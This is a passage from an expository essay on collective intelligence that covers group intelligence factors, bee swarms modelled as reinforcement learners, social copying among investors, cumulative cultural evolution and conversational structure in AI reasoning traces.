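Rowe and colleagues concluded that one factor covered their two vocabulary tests and another covered puzzles, brainstorming and memory. They liken these to crystallised intelligence, which draws on knowledge, and fluid intelligence, which deals with new problems. Their two-factor model fit the data better than a single factor, but the improvement was slightly too small to be statistically significant, and neither model fit well by the usual standards. Any test battery with two vocabulary tests is also likely to produce a vocabulary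 factor. The study therefore shows that c is hard to confirm in a small sample, and gives only weak evidence that it doesn't exist.

Because each group does so few tasks, the choice of tasks can decide the result. Rowe and colleagues describe a review by Graf-Drasch and co-authors, who found a single factor in well-structured tasks, such as logical puzzles and numerical reasoning, but several factors in looser tasks involving planning, conflict or creativity. *The Task Space* maps 102 tasks from research on teams so that researchers can measure how similar any two are and check whether studies with conflicting results used comparable tasks.

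Unreliable scores add to the problem by lowering the observed correlations between tasks. The reliability of a score is the share of its variance that would reappear if the group took an equivalent test again. If two tasks have a true correlation of 0.45 but each score has a reliability of only 0.6, researchers will observe a correlation of about 0.45 × 0.6, or 0.27. A supporter of c can therefore argue that the real factor is stronger than it looks. A critic can answer that lack of effort, which affects every task at once, raises the correlations. Researchers would need to measure the same groups repeatedly to tell which error is larger.

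*The Structure of Collective Intelligence* (Kommol, Riedl and Woolley, 2025) proposes a compromise of sorts, in which a general factor sits above three narrower ones that it identifies as collective memory, attention and reasoning. It found this structure in data from 22 studies, covering the same number of groups as the 2021 analysis. The structure fitted best in established groups, whose members had had time to learn to work together. It brings c closer to modern theories of individual intelligence, which also place narrower abilities below g. But Riedl and Woolley also worked on the 2021 analysis, so c still lacks independent confirmation.

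Predictions of performance outside the laboratory could do more to settle the dispute, but researchers have tested few so far. Rowe and colleagues asked groups to rank 15 items by their usefulness to a crew stranded on the moon, and found that total scores on the group tests hardly predicted the results (a correlation of 0.11). They also obtained grades for university group assignments from 30 of the students. These grades correlated at 0.47 with group test scores and at 0.40 with individual IQ, but with so few students the difference is far too small to show which is the better predictor.

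### Do groups beat their best member?

Even if c is real, it only ranks groups against one another. The group with the highest c in a study might still do worse than its best member working alone. *Collective intelligence in teams* therefore treats research on c and research on synergy separately.

The best-known test of whether groups outperform their best member took place in university classrooms. Michaelsen, Watson and Black (1989) had students take multiple-choice and true/false tests alone, then immediately retake them as a group. Both scores counted towards their grades, so students had good reason to try. Of 222 groups, 215 scored higher than their best member had alone.

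Tindale and Larson objected in 1992 that total scores hide what happens on each question. Suppose that on a ten-question test Ann answers questions 1 to 7 correctly, Ben 3 to 8 and Carla 5 to 9. Ann scores best, with 7. But at least one member knows the answer to each of the first nine questions, so the group could score 9 just by recognising the right answer whenever a member has it. If the group scores 8, it beats Ann but misses at least one question that a member answered correctly. When Tindale and Larson applied this standard to the classroom data, the groups never reached it. In 1995 Stasson and Bradshaw likewise concluded that groups could beat their best member on total scores but showed no such advantage question by question.

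So the students probably gained mainly by combining what different members already knew. They may also have worked out some answers that nobody had found alone, but only if they lost a larger number that somebody had found. The question-by-question standard is very hard to meet on tests like these, because it counts lucky guesses. If three people guess at random on a true/false question, at least one will be right 87.5% of the time, but the group has no way of knowing which one.

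The classroom study also gave the groups an advantage, since they saw every question a second time. An equal comparison would have given the best student a second attempt too. That probably would not have reversed a result as lopsided as 215 to 7, but it could have narrowed the groups' margin.

### What would a group factor reveal?

If independent researchers confirmed c and showed that members' IQ explains little of it, that would mean groups differ in a broad ability that individual IQ tests miss. This ability would be closer to intelligence in Legg and Hutter's sense than a swarm's skill at choosing nests is. The finding would still be about groups' performance and not their goals, because the experimenters chose every task.

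A general factor would also not prove that a single ability lies behind it. The psychologist Godfrey Thomson made this point against Spearman in 1916. If groups have 100 independent, equally important skills, and each task draws on a random 28 of them, any two tasks will share on average about eight of their 28 skills, so their scores will correlate at about 0.28. This is the correlation Woolley and colleagues found, and here it arises without any general ability. Factor analysis cannot distinguish this case from one in which a single ability affects every task.

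The ability might still belong to the members. Social perceptiveness is an individual trait, even though it is useful only around other people, and a group may do well simply because it contains people who have it. Researchers could test this by moving people between groups. If certain people raise the scores of every group they join, much of what c measures is an individual skill that IQ tests miss. If the same people do well in one combination and badly in another, and the difference persists across new tasks, the ability depends on the combination, and testing the members one at a time could not detect it.

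## How can a group learn when its members do not?

Most of the experiments on human groups measured how well a group performed but didn't follow it long enough to see whether it learned. A group can learn because its members do, as a football team does by practising. But it can also improve while each member keeps following the same fixed rule, if the number of members doing each thing changes, or how strongly they influence one another. Honeybees choosing a nest are a good example because researchers have described the process mathematically.

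### From scouting to quorum

*The Hive Mind is a Single Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Soma, Bouteiller and colleagues, 2024) summarises how a swarm's few hundred scouts reach a decision. After inspecting a cavity, a scout performs a waggle dance, which shows other bees where the site is, and it dances longer if the site seems better. Other scouts follow the first dance they come across, inspect the site and then dance for it in turn. A scout eventually stops dancing and is free to follow another dance. When the number of scouts favouring one site reaches a threshold that biologists call a quorum, the whole swarm flies to it.

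Suppose ten scout bees return from each of two nest sites. Those from the better site dance for 80 seconds each, and those from the worse site for 40. The better site gets 800 seconds of dancing and the other gets 400, so a free scout that follows the first dance it meets has a two in three chance of going to the better site. The scout doesn't need to compare the sites, and Soma and colleagues cite evidence that nest-hunting bees don't meaningfully compare them.

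### The swarm as a single learner

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward for each and shifts towards the actions that bring the most reward. The simplest test of this is the multi-armed bandit, named after slot machines. The agent has several levers whose average rewards it doesn't know, and it must find the best one by pulling them.

Soma and colleagues proved that a very large population of bees following the dance rule changes exactly as a single reinforcement learning agent would, on average, when facing a bandit problem. In the proof, each part of the swarm corresponds to a part of that agent.

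| In the swarm | In the single agent |
|---|---|
| Share of scouts committed to a site | Probability of choosing an action |
| A scout's estimate of the site's quality | Reward for the action |
| One scout's visit | One trial |
| One round of visits and dances | One update of the probabilities |

The group's side of the proof follows from the dancing times. If a share p of the scouts favours a site of quality q, and v is the average quality across all scouts, that site receives a fraction p × q / v of all the dancing. Every scout then adopts the site of the first dance it meets, so

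new share = old share × quality / average quality

For two sites of quality 0.8 and 0.4 that start with equal support, the shares change as follows.

| Round | Share at better site | Share at worse site | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.72 |
| 3 | 0.89 | 0.11 | 0.76 |

The average quality of the sites that scouts favour rises from 0.60 to 0.76, although neither site changes and no scout becomes a better judge. One site is twice as good as the other, so the ratio of their supporters doubles each round, going from 1:1 to 8:1 in three rounds. If the qualities were 0.8 and 0.7, the swarm would need 16 rounds to pass 8:1.

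The proof compares the swarm with an agent that uses an algorithm Soma and colleagues call Maynard-Cross Learning. After choosing an action and receiving a reward r, the agent raises that action's probability by (r / v) × (1 − p), where p is the action's current probability and v is the average reward the agent expects. It lowers the probability of every other action by r / v times that action's current probability. Suppose the agent chooses between our two sites with equal probability. Visiting the better site raises the better site's probability by (0.8 / 0.6) × 0.5, or 0.67, and visiting the worse site lowers it by (0.4 / 0.6) × 0.5, or 0.33. Each happens half the time, so the better site's probability rises by 0.17 on average, from 0.50 to 0.67, as it does in the swarm.

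A lone agent could not take such large steps. One visit to the better site would raise its probability of choosing that site from 0.50 to 1.17, which is impossible, so the agent has to scale down each step and learn slowly. The swarm avoids this problem because each of its N scouts contributes only 1/N of the total change. A swarm with 300 scouts is in effect a learner that runs 300 trials at once. In simulations, swarms whose members only copied one another agreed on a site much sooner than bees that each ran the learning algorithm alone.

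The paper also reports a match with an older algorithm, Cross Learning, which the economist John Cross published in 1973 as a model of how individuals learn. This match is harder to dismiss as contrived, because Cross Learning, unlike the first algorithm, was not derived from the bees' rule. It corresponds to a population in which each member meets another at random and switches to that member's option with a probability equal to the option's quality. In our example, this rule raises the better site's share from 0.50 to 0.60 in the first round, so the population learns more slowly than it does under the dance rule.

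### How real swarms differ

The equivalence is exact only for an infinite population that is well mixed, meaning that a scout is equally likely to meet any other. Soma and colleagues therefore simulated finite swarms choosing among ten sites. With 500 scouts, the swarm closely followed the equation and settled on the best site. Much smaller swarms often settled on a worse one, because chance could eliminate the best site's few supporters early on. Swarms still behaved much as the theory predicts when scouts met only others in neighbourhoods of five. But when each scout copied a single random neighbour, the swarm learned nothing, because longer dances no longer gave better sites an advantage. The simulation settings were somewhat arbitrary, so we cannot infer from these numbers how many scouts a real swarm needs.

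Pure copying would also prevent a swarm from adopting a site that its scouts discover late, because a site with no supporters has a share of zero, and zero times any quality is still zero. Real swarms can adopt such sites because scouts sometimes commit to a site without having followed a dance, which gives new sites their first supporters. In Seeley and Buhrman's island experiment, one swarm chose the large box although its scouts had found it last.

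Under the equation, a very large swarm also never decides between two equally good sites, because their shares stay the same. Real scouts give one another stop signals that interrupt dancing and help break deadlocks between similar sites. They may also switch sites before they finish advertising, and the quorum ends the process before everyone agrees. Soma and colleagues' proof therefore covers only one important part of the bees' behaviour, as they acknowledge.

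Soma and colleagues found that simulated members learned faster if they compared their own site's quality with another's before switching. Bees may skip this comparison because copying is simpler. A scout only needs to know which site another bee is advertising, and doesn't have to remember or communicate a number for its quality.

Evolution can favour such a rule even if it makes individual scouts look foolish. Leonard and Levin (2022) argue in *Collective intelligence as a public good* that when natural selection acts on a whole group, as it does on the neurons in a brain, it should favour whatever behaviour makes the group perform best. When it acts mainly on individuals, as in fish schools and bird flocks, members' interests may conflict and the group may achieve less than it could. Bees in a swarm are close relatives and share an interest in finding a good home, so a scout has little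 to gain from exaggerating how good its site is.

A group can also learn to divide itself between options. Soma and colleagues simulated foragers at two food sites that each had a quality of 0.7 when empty. Crowding reduced the quality of one site by 0.1 times its share of the foragers, and of the other by 0.4 times its share. About 80% of the foragers ended up at the site less affected by crowding. With an 80/20 split, both sites had a quality of 0.62 (0.7 − 0.1 × 0.8 and 0.7 − 0.4 × 0.2), so no forager could do better by moving, though none knew about this balance or aimed for it.

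### Investors who copy one another

People often choose restaurants, careers and investments by looking at what others have chosen. *Bayesian collective learning emerges from heuristic social learning* (Krafft, Shmueli and colleagues, 2021) studies this on eToro, an online platform where users can put their own money into automatically copying another user's trades. The paper proposes that people choose whom to copy in two steps. A person first considers a trader drawn at random, with probability proportional to the trader's number of followers. The person then looks at that trader's latest result and is more likely to accept the trader if it was a profit. Anyone who rejects a trader draws again.

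For example, suppose people accept a trader 60% of the time after a profit and 40% of the time after a loss.

| Trader | Share of followers | Latest result | Share × chance of acceptance | New share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | Loss | 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 | 40% |
| B | 30% | Profit | 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 | 36% |
| C | 20% | Profit | 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 | 24% |

This is the bees' equation with the chance of acceptance in place of the quality of a site. It is also Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities given new evidence. Suppose exactly one trader is skilled and makes a profit on 60% of days, and the others on 50%. An ideal statistician who first gave A, B and C probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% of being the skilled one would revise them to 40%, 36% and 24%.

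If traders start equally popular and the population is infinite, each trader's share of followers always equals the probability that this statistician would calculate from all the results so far. Followers need to remember only the latest result, because popularity already summarises the earlier ones. Followers also remain spread across several traders, so the group keeps gathering evidence about the less popular ones. In this respect the group resembles Thompson sampling, an effective algorithm that chooses each option with the probability that it is the best.

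The match no longer holds if people give popularity too much weight. If they considered traders in proportion to the square of their popularity, trader A's share of followers would rise from 50% to 56% after a loss. *Human collective intelligence as distributed Bayesian inference* (Krafft, Zheng and colleagues, 2016) found in simulations that groups did far worse when members departed even slightly from considering traders in proportion to their popularity. Mistaken beliefs about how often a skilled trader makes a profit did much less harm.

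The researchers tested the model on a year of data from 57,455 eToro users. Traders gained followers when they did well and lost them when they did badly, and both effects were stronger for popular traders. The two-step rule reproduced this pattern, while five rival models did not. But in a second year of data, a model based on popularity alone came closer to matching the two-step rule's predictions. The data also came from ordinary use of the site, which let people sort traders by popularity, so the site's design may explain part of the pattern.

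There may also have been little for these users to learn. Most traders' average returns were close to zero before fees. In the fitted model, users accepted a trader 51% of the time after a profit and 49% of the time after a loss. At that rate, the ratio of one trader's followers to another's would double after about 17 days on which the first made a profit and the second made a loss. Users who copied others tended to do better than those who traded for themselves, but often they only lost less. The study is therefore better evidence of how people copy than of how much they gain from it.

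Simple copying can also be safer than sophisticated reasoning. *Naïve information aggregation in human social learning* (2024) found that simulated learners who assumed their peers were rational made systematic mistakes about where noisy human messages came from. It proposes that people succeed as a group by signalling and pooling information naively. But more capable members can help too. *An Active Inference Model of Collective Intelligence* (Kaufmann, Gupta and Taylor, 2021) simulated two agents searching for food on a ring of 60 cells. The agents did better as a pair when they could infer each other's beliefs and align their goals.

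### Networks that store what they have learned

A swarm stores what it learns about nest sites in the share of scouts at each site, and loses it once the decision is over. Connections between members can last longer. In *Global Adaptation in Networks of Selfish Components*, Watson, Mills and Buckley simulated agents that could change both their behaviour and the strength of their ties to one another, always for their own immediate benefit.

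One of their networks works like 100 firms that must each choose between two technical standards. The firms form 20 clusters of five. Each firm has ties of strength 1 to the other four firms in its cluster and 0.01 to the 95 firms outside it. A firm gains from every partner that uses the same standard and loses from every partner that doesn't, in proportion to the strength of the tie. All 100 firms would be best off with a single standard, but they easily get stuck with a mix of the two. If a cluster has settled on the less common standard, a firm that switches alone stops matching its four cluster partners, whose ties have a total strength of 4, to match outside firms whose ties total at most 0.95. Each cluster can get stuck on either standard, so there are 2²⁰, or about a million, stable arrangements, and only the two in which all firms share a standard are the best.

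Watson and colleagues repeatedly scrambled all the agents' choices and let the agents settle again. With fixed ties, only 0.08% of these runs ended in a best arrangement, and the network took 1,010 runs on average to find one for the first time. The researchers then let each agent slowly strengthen the ties that benefited it and weaken the others. With this change, the network first found a best arrangement after 76 runs on average, and after 150 runs it found one 95.8% of the time. The researchers scored every arrangement by the original ties, so the new ties could improve the score only by changing which arrangements the agents settled into.

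These selfish adjustments follow the same rule as a classic model of learning in the brain. In 1949 the psychologist Donald Hebb proposed that the connection between two neurons grows stronger when they are active together. A network that changes this way can become an associative memory, which recovers a whole stored pattern from part of it. In the example, the weak ties between two clusters lead them to settle on the same standard slightly more often than not. Each time they do, those ties grow stronger and make agreement more likely in the next run. The network can also combine parts of different past arrangements, which helps it find a best arrangement that it has never reached.

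The process works only if the agents are disturbed regularly and their ties change slowly. Without disturbances, the agents reinforce whichever arrangement they reach first, however bad it is. Watson and colleagues assumed that every tie matters equally to both partners, which rules out relationships like that of predator and prey. They expect similar results in some less symmetrical networks, but did not test them.

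Unlike scouts, these agents learn which partners suit them at the moment. But none of them knows the total score or tries to raise it, and none stores a complete arrangement. This kind of recall does not require living parts. *Hopfield Networks as Models of Emergent Function in Biology* (2025) describes mixtures of molecules that assemble themselves into a target structure from incomplete chemical cues, much as an associative memory completes a pattern.

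### Experiments with fish, ants and people

These models show how a group could learn. The best-known animal experiments mostly test whether groups can solve problems that their members cannot solve alone, rather than how groups learn, but some also show where a group stores information.

In *Emergent Sensing of Complex Environments by Mobile Animal Groups* (2013), Berdahl, Torney and colleagues studied golden shiners, small schooling fish that prefer the dark. They projected a moving pattern of light with a dark centre onto a tank and tested groups of one to 256 fish. Fish swam faster in bright light, but without social influence they did not reliably turn towards darker water (Princeton University, *The effective collective*, 2013). Large groups found the dark region and followed it as it moved.

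The school steers because its members swim at different speeds. Fish on the darker side slow down while those on the brighter side keep going, and since the fish stay together, the school turns towards the dark. According to Time's *Smart Fish*, Berdahl compared this to a Segway, which turns when one wheel moves more slowly than the other. The differences in speed across the school reflect which way the light is fading, so no single fish needs to know the direction. A wider school covers a larger difference in brightness.

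This goes beyond the usual sharing of information, in which at least one member has noticed something useful. For example, *Sensory collectives in natural systems* describes bats that listen for neighbours that have encountered prey, which each of those neighbours can detect for itself. More capable members still help a school. In *Collective gradient sensing in fish schools*, Puckett, Pokhrel and Giannini (2018) compared golden shiners with rummy-nose tetras, which can individually sense the direction of the light. The tetras did better in tests of schools of 16 to 128 fish. The shiners' school doesn't learn in the strict sense either, because nothing in the explanation requires its response to improve over time.

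Takao Sasaki and Stephen Pratt studied ants that live in rock crevices and, like honeybees, choose new nests collectively. In 2012 they offered lone ants and whole colonies either two nests or eight, half of them good and half poor. Lone ants made worse choices when there were eight nests, but colonies did not. In a colony, each ant typically visited only a few of the sites, so none had to assess all eight. The comparison was unequal, though, because a colony can make many more visits than one ant can.

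In 2011 Sasaki and Pratt tested whether a decoy could mislead the ants. They offered a choice between two nests, each better than the other in one respect, and then added a third that was clearly worse than one of the two. The third nest should not affect the choice between the first two, but it changed the preferences of lone ants, though not those of colonies. An ant that visits only one site has nothing to compare it with, so a decoy has less chance to distort its judgment.

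A 2013 experiment by Sasaki and Pratt comes closer to showing that colonies learn. They had ant colonies choose repeatedly between nests that differed in only one feature. When the colonies later had to trade that feature off against another, they gave it more weight than before. The colonies improved with experience, but the researchers tested them as wholes, so individual ants may have done the learning.

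In 2025 Dreyer and colleagues published an experiment that gave ants and people the same puzzle at different scales. The solvers had to move a T-shaped load through two narrow openings between three chambers, which required the right sequence of turns. The researchers tested ants alone, in groups of about seven and in groups of about 80, and people alone, in groups of six to nine and in groups of 26. In some trials, people could not speak or gesture, and wore masks and sunglasses to hide their expressions.

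Larger groups of ants did better. When many ants pull together, they keep the load moving in the same direction for a while, even after it hits a wall. The load then slides along the wall and often reaches an opening, instead of returning to where it started. Dreyer and colleagues describe this persistence as a short-term memory. The ants' coordinated pulling stores the load's recent direction, although no single ant understands the puzzle.

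People did better than ants on average because they understood how the whole puzzle worked. But groups of people who could not communicate did worse than people working alone. Unlike the ants, they had competing plans to reconcile, and they tended to make the most obvious-looking move, such as pulling straight towards the exit, since everyone could agree on it without talking.

### Is "the group learns" only a way of describing the members?

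A sceptic can accept all of these results and still regard "the swarm learns" as shorthand for what its members do. On this view, once we have described how scouts visit sites, dance and follow one another, we have described everything the swarm does. The equivalence proof partly supports this view, because it derives all of the swarm's behaviour from the rule its members follow.

But a summary of many parts can be useful, as pressure is for predicting how water flows. The share of scouts at each site plays the same role for a swarm. In the worked example, the shares and the sites' qualities are enough to predict that support for the better site will rise from 0.50 to about 0.67, regardless of which bees are at each site. This meets Krakauer and colleagues' standard for emergence because the local mechanism is also known.

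The proof also shows which kind of learning takes place, so biologists can test the claim. If scouts danced equally long for every site, each site's share of supporters would change only by chance, and the swarm would not be learning. If they dance in proportion to quality, the ratio of supporters should be multiplied each round by the ratio of the sites' qualities. Some facts are also true of the swarm but of none of its members. After the first round, the swarm favours the better site by two to one, while each scout supports only one site and still follows the same rule.

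Sometimes members respond to the group-level summary. Millhouse and colleagues describe an example from the complexity scientist Jessica Flack, in which monkeys signal submission to those they judge to be stronger. No monkey has seen every fight, but their combined signals are a better guide to who is dominant than any one monkey's judgment. The monkeys use this information to avoid dangerous fights, and a few clearly dominant individuals can safely break up fights between others. Similarly, eToro shows its users how many followers each trader has. In both cases the summary influences what members do next, as well as being convenient for researchers.

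A stronger objection is that the swarm's equation is too common to show that the swarm learns. Biologists use equations of the same form to describe natural selection, in which types that reproduce faster than average increase their share of a population. Soma and colleagues accept that their argument extends to natural selection. If the equation is enough to make a swarm a learner, then a population of bacteria evolving drug resistance is also a learner.

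We can accept this conclusion if learning only means improving with experience, but learning in that sense is a modest achievement. The agent in the proof faces the same choice every time and ignores circumstances. It could not learn to prefer one kind of nest in a wet year and another in a dry one, or to give up a good option now for a better one later. It is therefore far from intelligent by Legg and Hutter's standard. The proof also does not show whether the reward the agent pursues is a goal of the swarm or only of the bees.

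## How much of a person's intelligence comes from other people?

Unlike bees, which bring simple rules to their swarm, people bring language, arithmetic and methods of reasoning that they learned from others. Some researchers conclude that a person thinking alone is already using a collective ability. If they are right, comparing a group's intelligence with that of its members is misleading, because the members' own intelligence comes from a much larger group.

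In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) argue that human intelligence is "already a collective property, not an individual one". They attribute its great advances to new forms of social organisation, not to better individual brains. In their account, language let people build on earlier generations' knowledge, and writing, law and bureaucracy let institutions coordinate people over longer periods than any participant could. Their example is a Sumerian scribe who ran a grain accounting system without understanding its role in the wider economy. They conclude that the system was more intelligent than the scribe. They expect AI to advance in the same way, through societies of agents with institutions modelled on courts and markets.

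This argument makes one claim about where people's abilities come from and another about where they are located. The first can be true without the second, since someone who learned to swim from a teacher can still swim alone. The scribe is also a doubtful example. The accounting system did one job, while the scribe could presumably also haggle, tell a story and find the way home. By Legg and Hutter's definition, which requires success across a wide range of tasks, the scribe was more intelligent than the system.

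The claim about origins has more evidence behind it, much of it from research on how culture accumulates.

### Improvement without understanding

*Understanding cumulative cultural evolution* (Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, 2016) describes two stages of learning. People first learn a skill from their parents, then copy somebody else if they see that person doing better. Copying is imperfect, but now and then a learner improves on the original and others copy the improvement. After many generations, a bow or a kayak may be better than anything one person could have designed.

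People may not know why a technique they learned from others works. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* (O'Madagain and Tomasello, 2021) mentions Henrich's example of manioc, a root that can be poisonous if prepared badly. People have passed on the preparation method for generations without understanding the reasons for some of its steps.

In 2019 Maxime Derex and colleagues tested this idea on students in Lille. Each student tried to make a wheel roll down a one-metre track as fast as possible by moving four weights along its spokes. The students worked in chains of five, with five attempts each. Everyone after the first in the chain saw the previous student's last two settings and the resulting speeds. Afterwards they took a ten-question test in which they judged which of two wheels would be faster.

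In the 14 chains that passed on only settings and speeds, the average speed on a student's last attempt rose from 123.6 metres per hour for the first student to 145.7 for the fifth. The maximum was about 154, so this was more than 70% of the possible improvement. Average scores on the test hardly changed, at 4.6 for the first student and 4.5 for the fifth, so the students at the end of the chain apparently understood the wheels no better than those at the start.

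In another 14 chains, students could also pass on a written theory. Their wheels improved at about the same rate. A wheel's speed depends on how far the weights are from the axle and whether they are balanced around it. Students who inherited a theory about one of these factors understood that factor better and the other worse, and they tried a narrower range of settings. So students could pass on misunderstandings as well as good designs.

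These results don't show that individual reasoning was unimportant. The students did not choose settings at random, and many sensibly put more weight where it would help the wheel start rolling. All 140 students worked in chains, and none had a chain's full 25 attempts alone, so we cannot tell how much of the improvement required several people.

Later researchers have also questioned the test of understanding. In *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment* (2024), Högberg, Lombard and colleagues repeated the task with 90 people in Gothenburg. Wheel speeds rose again, but so did the quality of participants' written theories, at least until the fourth person in each chain. Better theories were associated with faster wheels, but scores on the ten-question test were not related to theory quality or wheel speed. Högberg and colleagues concluded that the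 test was flawed because it asked people to compare wheels when they had practised building them. They also describe an experiment in Lyon by François Osiurak and colleagues, who concluded that technical reasoning plays an important part in such improvements.

The Gothenburg participants had read their predecessors' theories, however, so their better understanding may also have accumulated along the chain. Together, the experiments suggest that designs can improve faster than people's understanding of them, but they don't show that designs can improve much without any understanding.

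### Did Tasmania lose technology because its population was small?

If people depend on accumulated culture, equally able people should achieve less when they have fewer others to learn from. Henrich argued in 2004 that this happened in Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from mainland Australia about 12,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, Aboriginal Tasmanians lacked several technologies that mainlanders used, including bone tools, fishhooks, nets and boomerangs. *Model 9*, a tutorial on Henrich's argument, stresses that it does not assume Tasmanians were less clever or skilful.

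In Henrich's model, every learner copies the most skilled person in the previous generation. Most learners fall short of that person, but a few do better through luck or talent. In a group of N learners,

change in average skill per generation = −α + β × (0.577 + ln N)

Here α is how far a typical learner falls short, β measures how much learners' results vary, and ln N is the natural logarithm of the group's size. A larger group is more likely to contain someone who outdoes the previous best. For example, if α is 5 and β is 1, a group of 1,000 gains about 2.5 units of skill per generation, while a group of 50 loses about 0.5. At these values, a group needs at least 84 learners to avoid a decline. For a harder skill, with an α of 7, it needs more than 600.

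In *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (2016), Vaesen, Collard and colleagues object that people in small-scale societies learn mainly from their parents. In simulations where everyone copied a parent, or everyone copied the most common behaviour, larger populations were no more skilful. They also doubt that a loss of skill would make people abandon a technology. A community whose nets bring in 90 fish a day instead of 100 might practise more or accept the smaller catch.

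Henrich and colleagues reply that the original model already allowed for learning from parents. If people copy the best person only a fraction p of the time and their parents otherwise, the whole right-hand side of the equation is multiplied by p. If p is 0.1, the group of 1,000 gains 0.25 units per generation instead of 2.5, and the group of 50 still declines. Population size has no effect only if nobody copies a more successful person, and there is good evidence that people do.

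The archaeological evidence is less favourable to Henrich. According to Leiden University's *Population size fails to explain the evolution of complex culture* (2016), Vaesen and colleagues found that the Tasmanian record conflicts with the models' predictions. Read's *Population Size Does Not Predict Artifact Complexity* (2012) bases the conclusion in its title on data from Tasmania, Arctic hunter-gatherers and fishing groups in Oceania. In their 2016 reply, Henrich and colleagues left Tasmania for a separate paper. They argued that the relevant number is how many people share information, which may differ greatly from how many live in one place. This is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to test, because archaeologists cannot easily tell who learned from whom thousands of years ago.

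Tasmania is weak evidence that people's abilities depend on the size of their group, but the proposed mechanism is plausible, and laboratory studies give the general idea better support. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study of cultural evolution*, a 2024 review, reports that improvements accumulate more readily in larger or partly connected groups.

### What individuals have to bring

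Individualists can accept that culture accumulates and still point out that no group of chimpanzees, however large, has produced science. Chimpanzees live in groups and learn some behaviour from one another, so they have the beginnings of culture. If interaction were enough to produce human intelligence, a large enough community of chimpanzees should eventually develop it too. Individualists conclude that something about individual humans must make the difference.

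In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) gave the same 16 kinds of task to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. The physical tasks included tracking a hidden reward, comparing quantities and using a stick to reach something. The social ones included learning a solution by watching someone, understanding a pointing gesture and working out what a person was trying to do.

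| Group | Physical tasks correct | Social tasks correct |
|---|---|---|
| Children | about 68% | about 74% |
| Chimpanzees | about 68% | 33–36% |
| Orangutans | about 59% | 33–36% |

Herrmann and colleagues concluded that humans have special skills for learning from and communicating with others, which develop early and help children acquire their other skills. If humans simply had higher general intelligence, the children should have done better on both kinds of task. Herrmann and colleagues suggest that a child who grew up outside any culture would develop few distinctively human abilities.

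The experiment has some weaknesses. All the testers were human, which may have helped the children with the social tasks, and the children had been using language for about a year. *Old and New Approaches to Animal Cognition* cites later evidence that chimpanzees can anticipate what someone with a false belief will do. The children were also much younger than the chimpanzees, whose average age was ten. Children later far surpass chimpanzees at physical tasks too, but the experiment cannot show how much of that progress comes from culture and how much from a maturing brain.

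Both sides can cite the main result. Collectivists can say that children become intelligent by absorbing what their society knows. Individualists can answer that the ability to absorb it belongs to each child, and that the researchers measured it by testing children one at a time.

Individual reasoning also matters after people have learned a technique. O'Madagain and Tomasello point out that someone who knows why a method works can adapt it when the materials or surroundings change, while someone who merely copies it may be stuck. *Cognitive requirements of cumulative culture* reports a basket-making experiment in which people with nobody to copy still designed baskets and improved them over several attempts.

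Exceptional individuals matter even in Henrich's model, since a skill advances only when at least one learner outdoes the previous best. But other people can partly replace them. In the example above, the best of 1,000 learners is on average only about one unit ahead of the second best, so if the best learner dies before anyone can copy them, the group loses less than half of one generation's gain. Real talent may be more unequal than the model assumes. Srinivasa Ramanujan produced results that astonished professional mathematicians, and the next-best student in his class could hardly have done the same work. But even he needed other people's work, since he taught himself much of advanced mathematics from a single book.

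### Why the question has no single percentage as its answer

Suppose, for illustration, that what people can achieve equals their individual capacity multiplied by the knowledge available to them. Two classmates with capacities of 10 and 12 and access to 100 units of knowledge achieve 1,000 and 1,200, a difference due entirely to individual capacity. Someone with a capacity of 12 who lived long ago, when only 5 units of knowledge were available, achieves 60. The difference between this person and the more able classmate is entirely cultural, because their capacities are equal. Someone with no capacity achieves nothing, however much knowledge is available.

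The share of a person's intelligence that comes from others depends on whom we compare. IQ tests compare people who mostly have access to similar knowledge, so individual differences stand out. Culture stands out when we compare people across history, and individual capacity does again when we compare people with chimpanzees. Some researchers believe that people learn even how to plan from others, which would make individual capacity partly cultural.

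Learning from others and learning alone can also strengthen each other. *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species* (Forss, Willems and colleagues, 2016) compared Sumatran orangutans, which are sociable in the wild, with the more solitary Bornean species. In zoos, where both lived in similar conditions, the Sumatrans were better at solving problems. This fits the idea that species with more chances to learn from others evolve better learning abilities in general, including the ability to learn alone. But the study compared only two species, so other differences between them could explain the result.

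Bingley, Haslam and Wiles (2024), in *Socially-Minded Intelligence*, apply a similar idea to everyday life. They imagine survivors of a plane crash on a desert island, one of whom wants above all to get home. A high IQ would help, and so would a cohesive group with varied skills. But the survivor also needs to know when to work with the group and when to leave it, for instance if the others decide to stay on the island forever. The same flexibility helps the group, which can split up to explore, or can listen to a member who disagrees. Bingley and colleagues call this ability "socially-minded intelligence" and apply the term to both individuals and groups.

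Bingley and colleagues also argue that a test taken alone underestimates someone who usually solves problems with other people. This seems right if intelligence is the ability to achieve one's goals in real surroundings, which normally include friends and colleagues. But that definition makes intelligence less stable, since a scientist would become less intelligent by moving to a worse laboratory. They predict that their measure would explain differences in performance that existing tests don't, but this still needs testing.

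Harré, Drysdale and Ruiz-Serra (2025) begin *An AI Theory of Mind Can Enhance Our Collective Intelligence* with the slogan "All intelligence is collective intelligence", but they argue that human groups differ from ant colonies because people can work out what others believe and want. So even on this strongly collectivist view, the intelligence of human groups relies on a sophisticated individual skill.

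### Conversations inside a single AI model

Evans and colleagues believe that single AI systems also contain societies. Their evidence comes from reasoning models, which are language models trained to write out their reasoning at length before they answer. *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (Kim, Lai and colleagues, 2026), which shares two authors with Evans's essay, examined the reasoning that two such models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, wrote out for 8,262 problems.

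The researchers used another language model to look for signs of conversation in the models' written reasoning, such as questions followed by answers, changes of perspective, and disagreements. After adjusting for length, DeepSeek-R1's reasoning was 34.5 percentage points more likely to contain questions and answers than that of a comparable model without the reasoning training, and 21 points more likely to contain changes of perspective. Conversation was also more common on harder problems.

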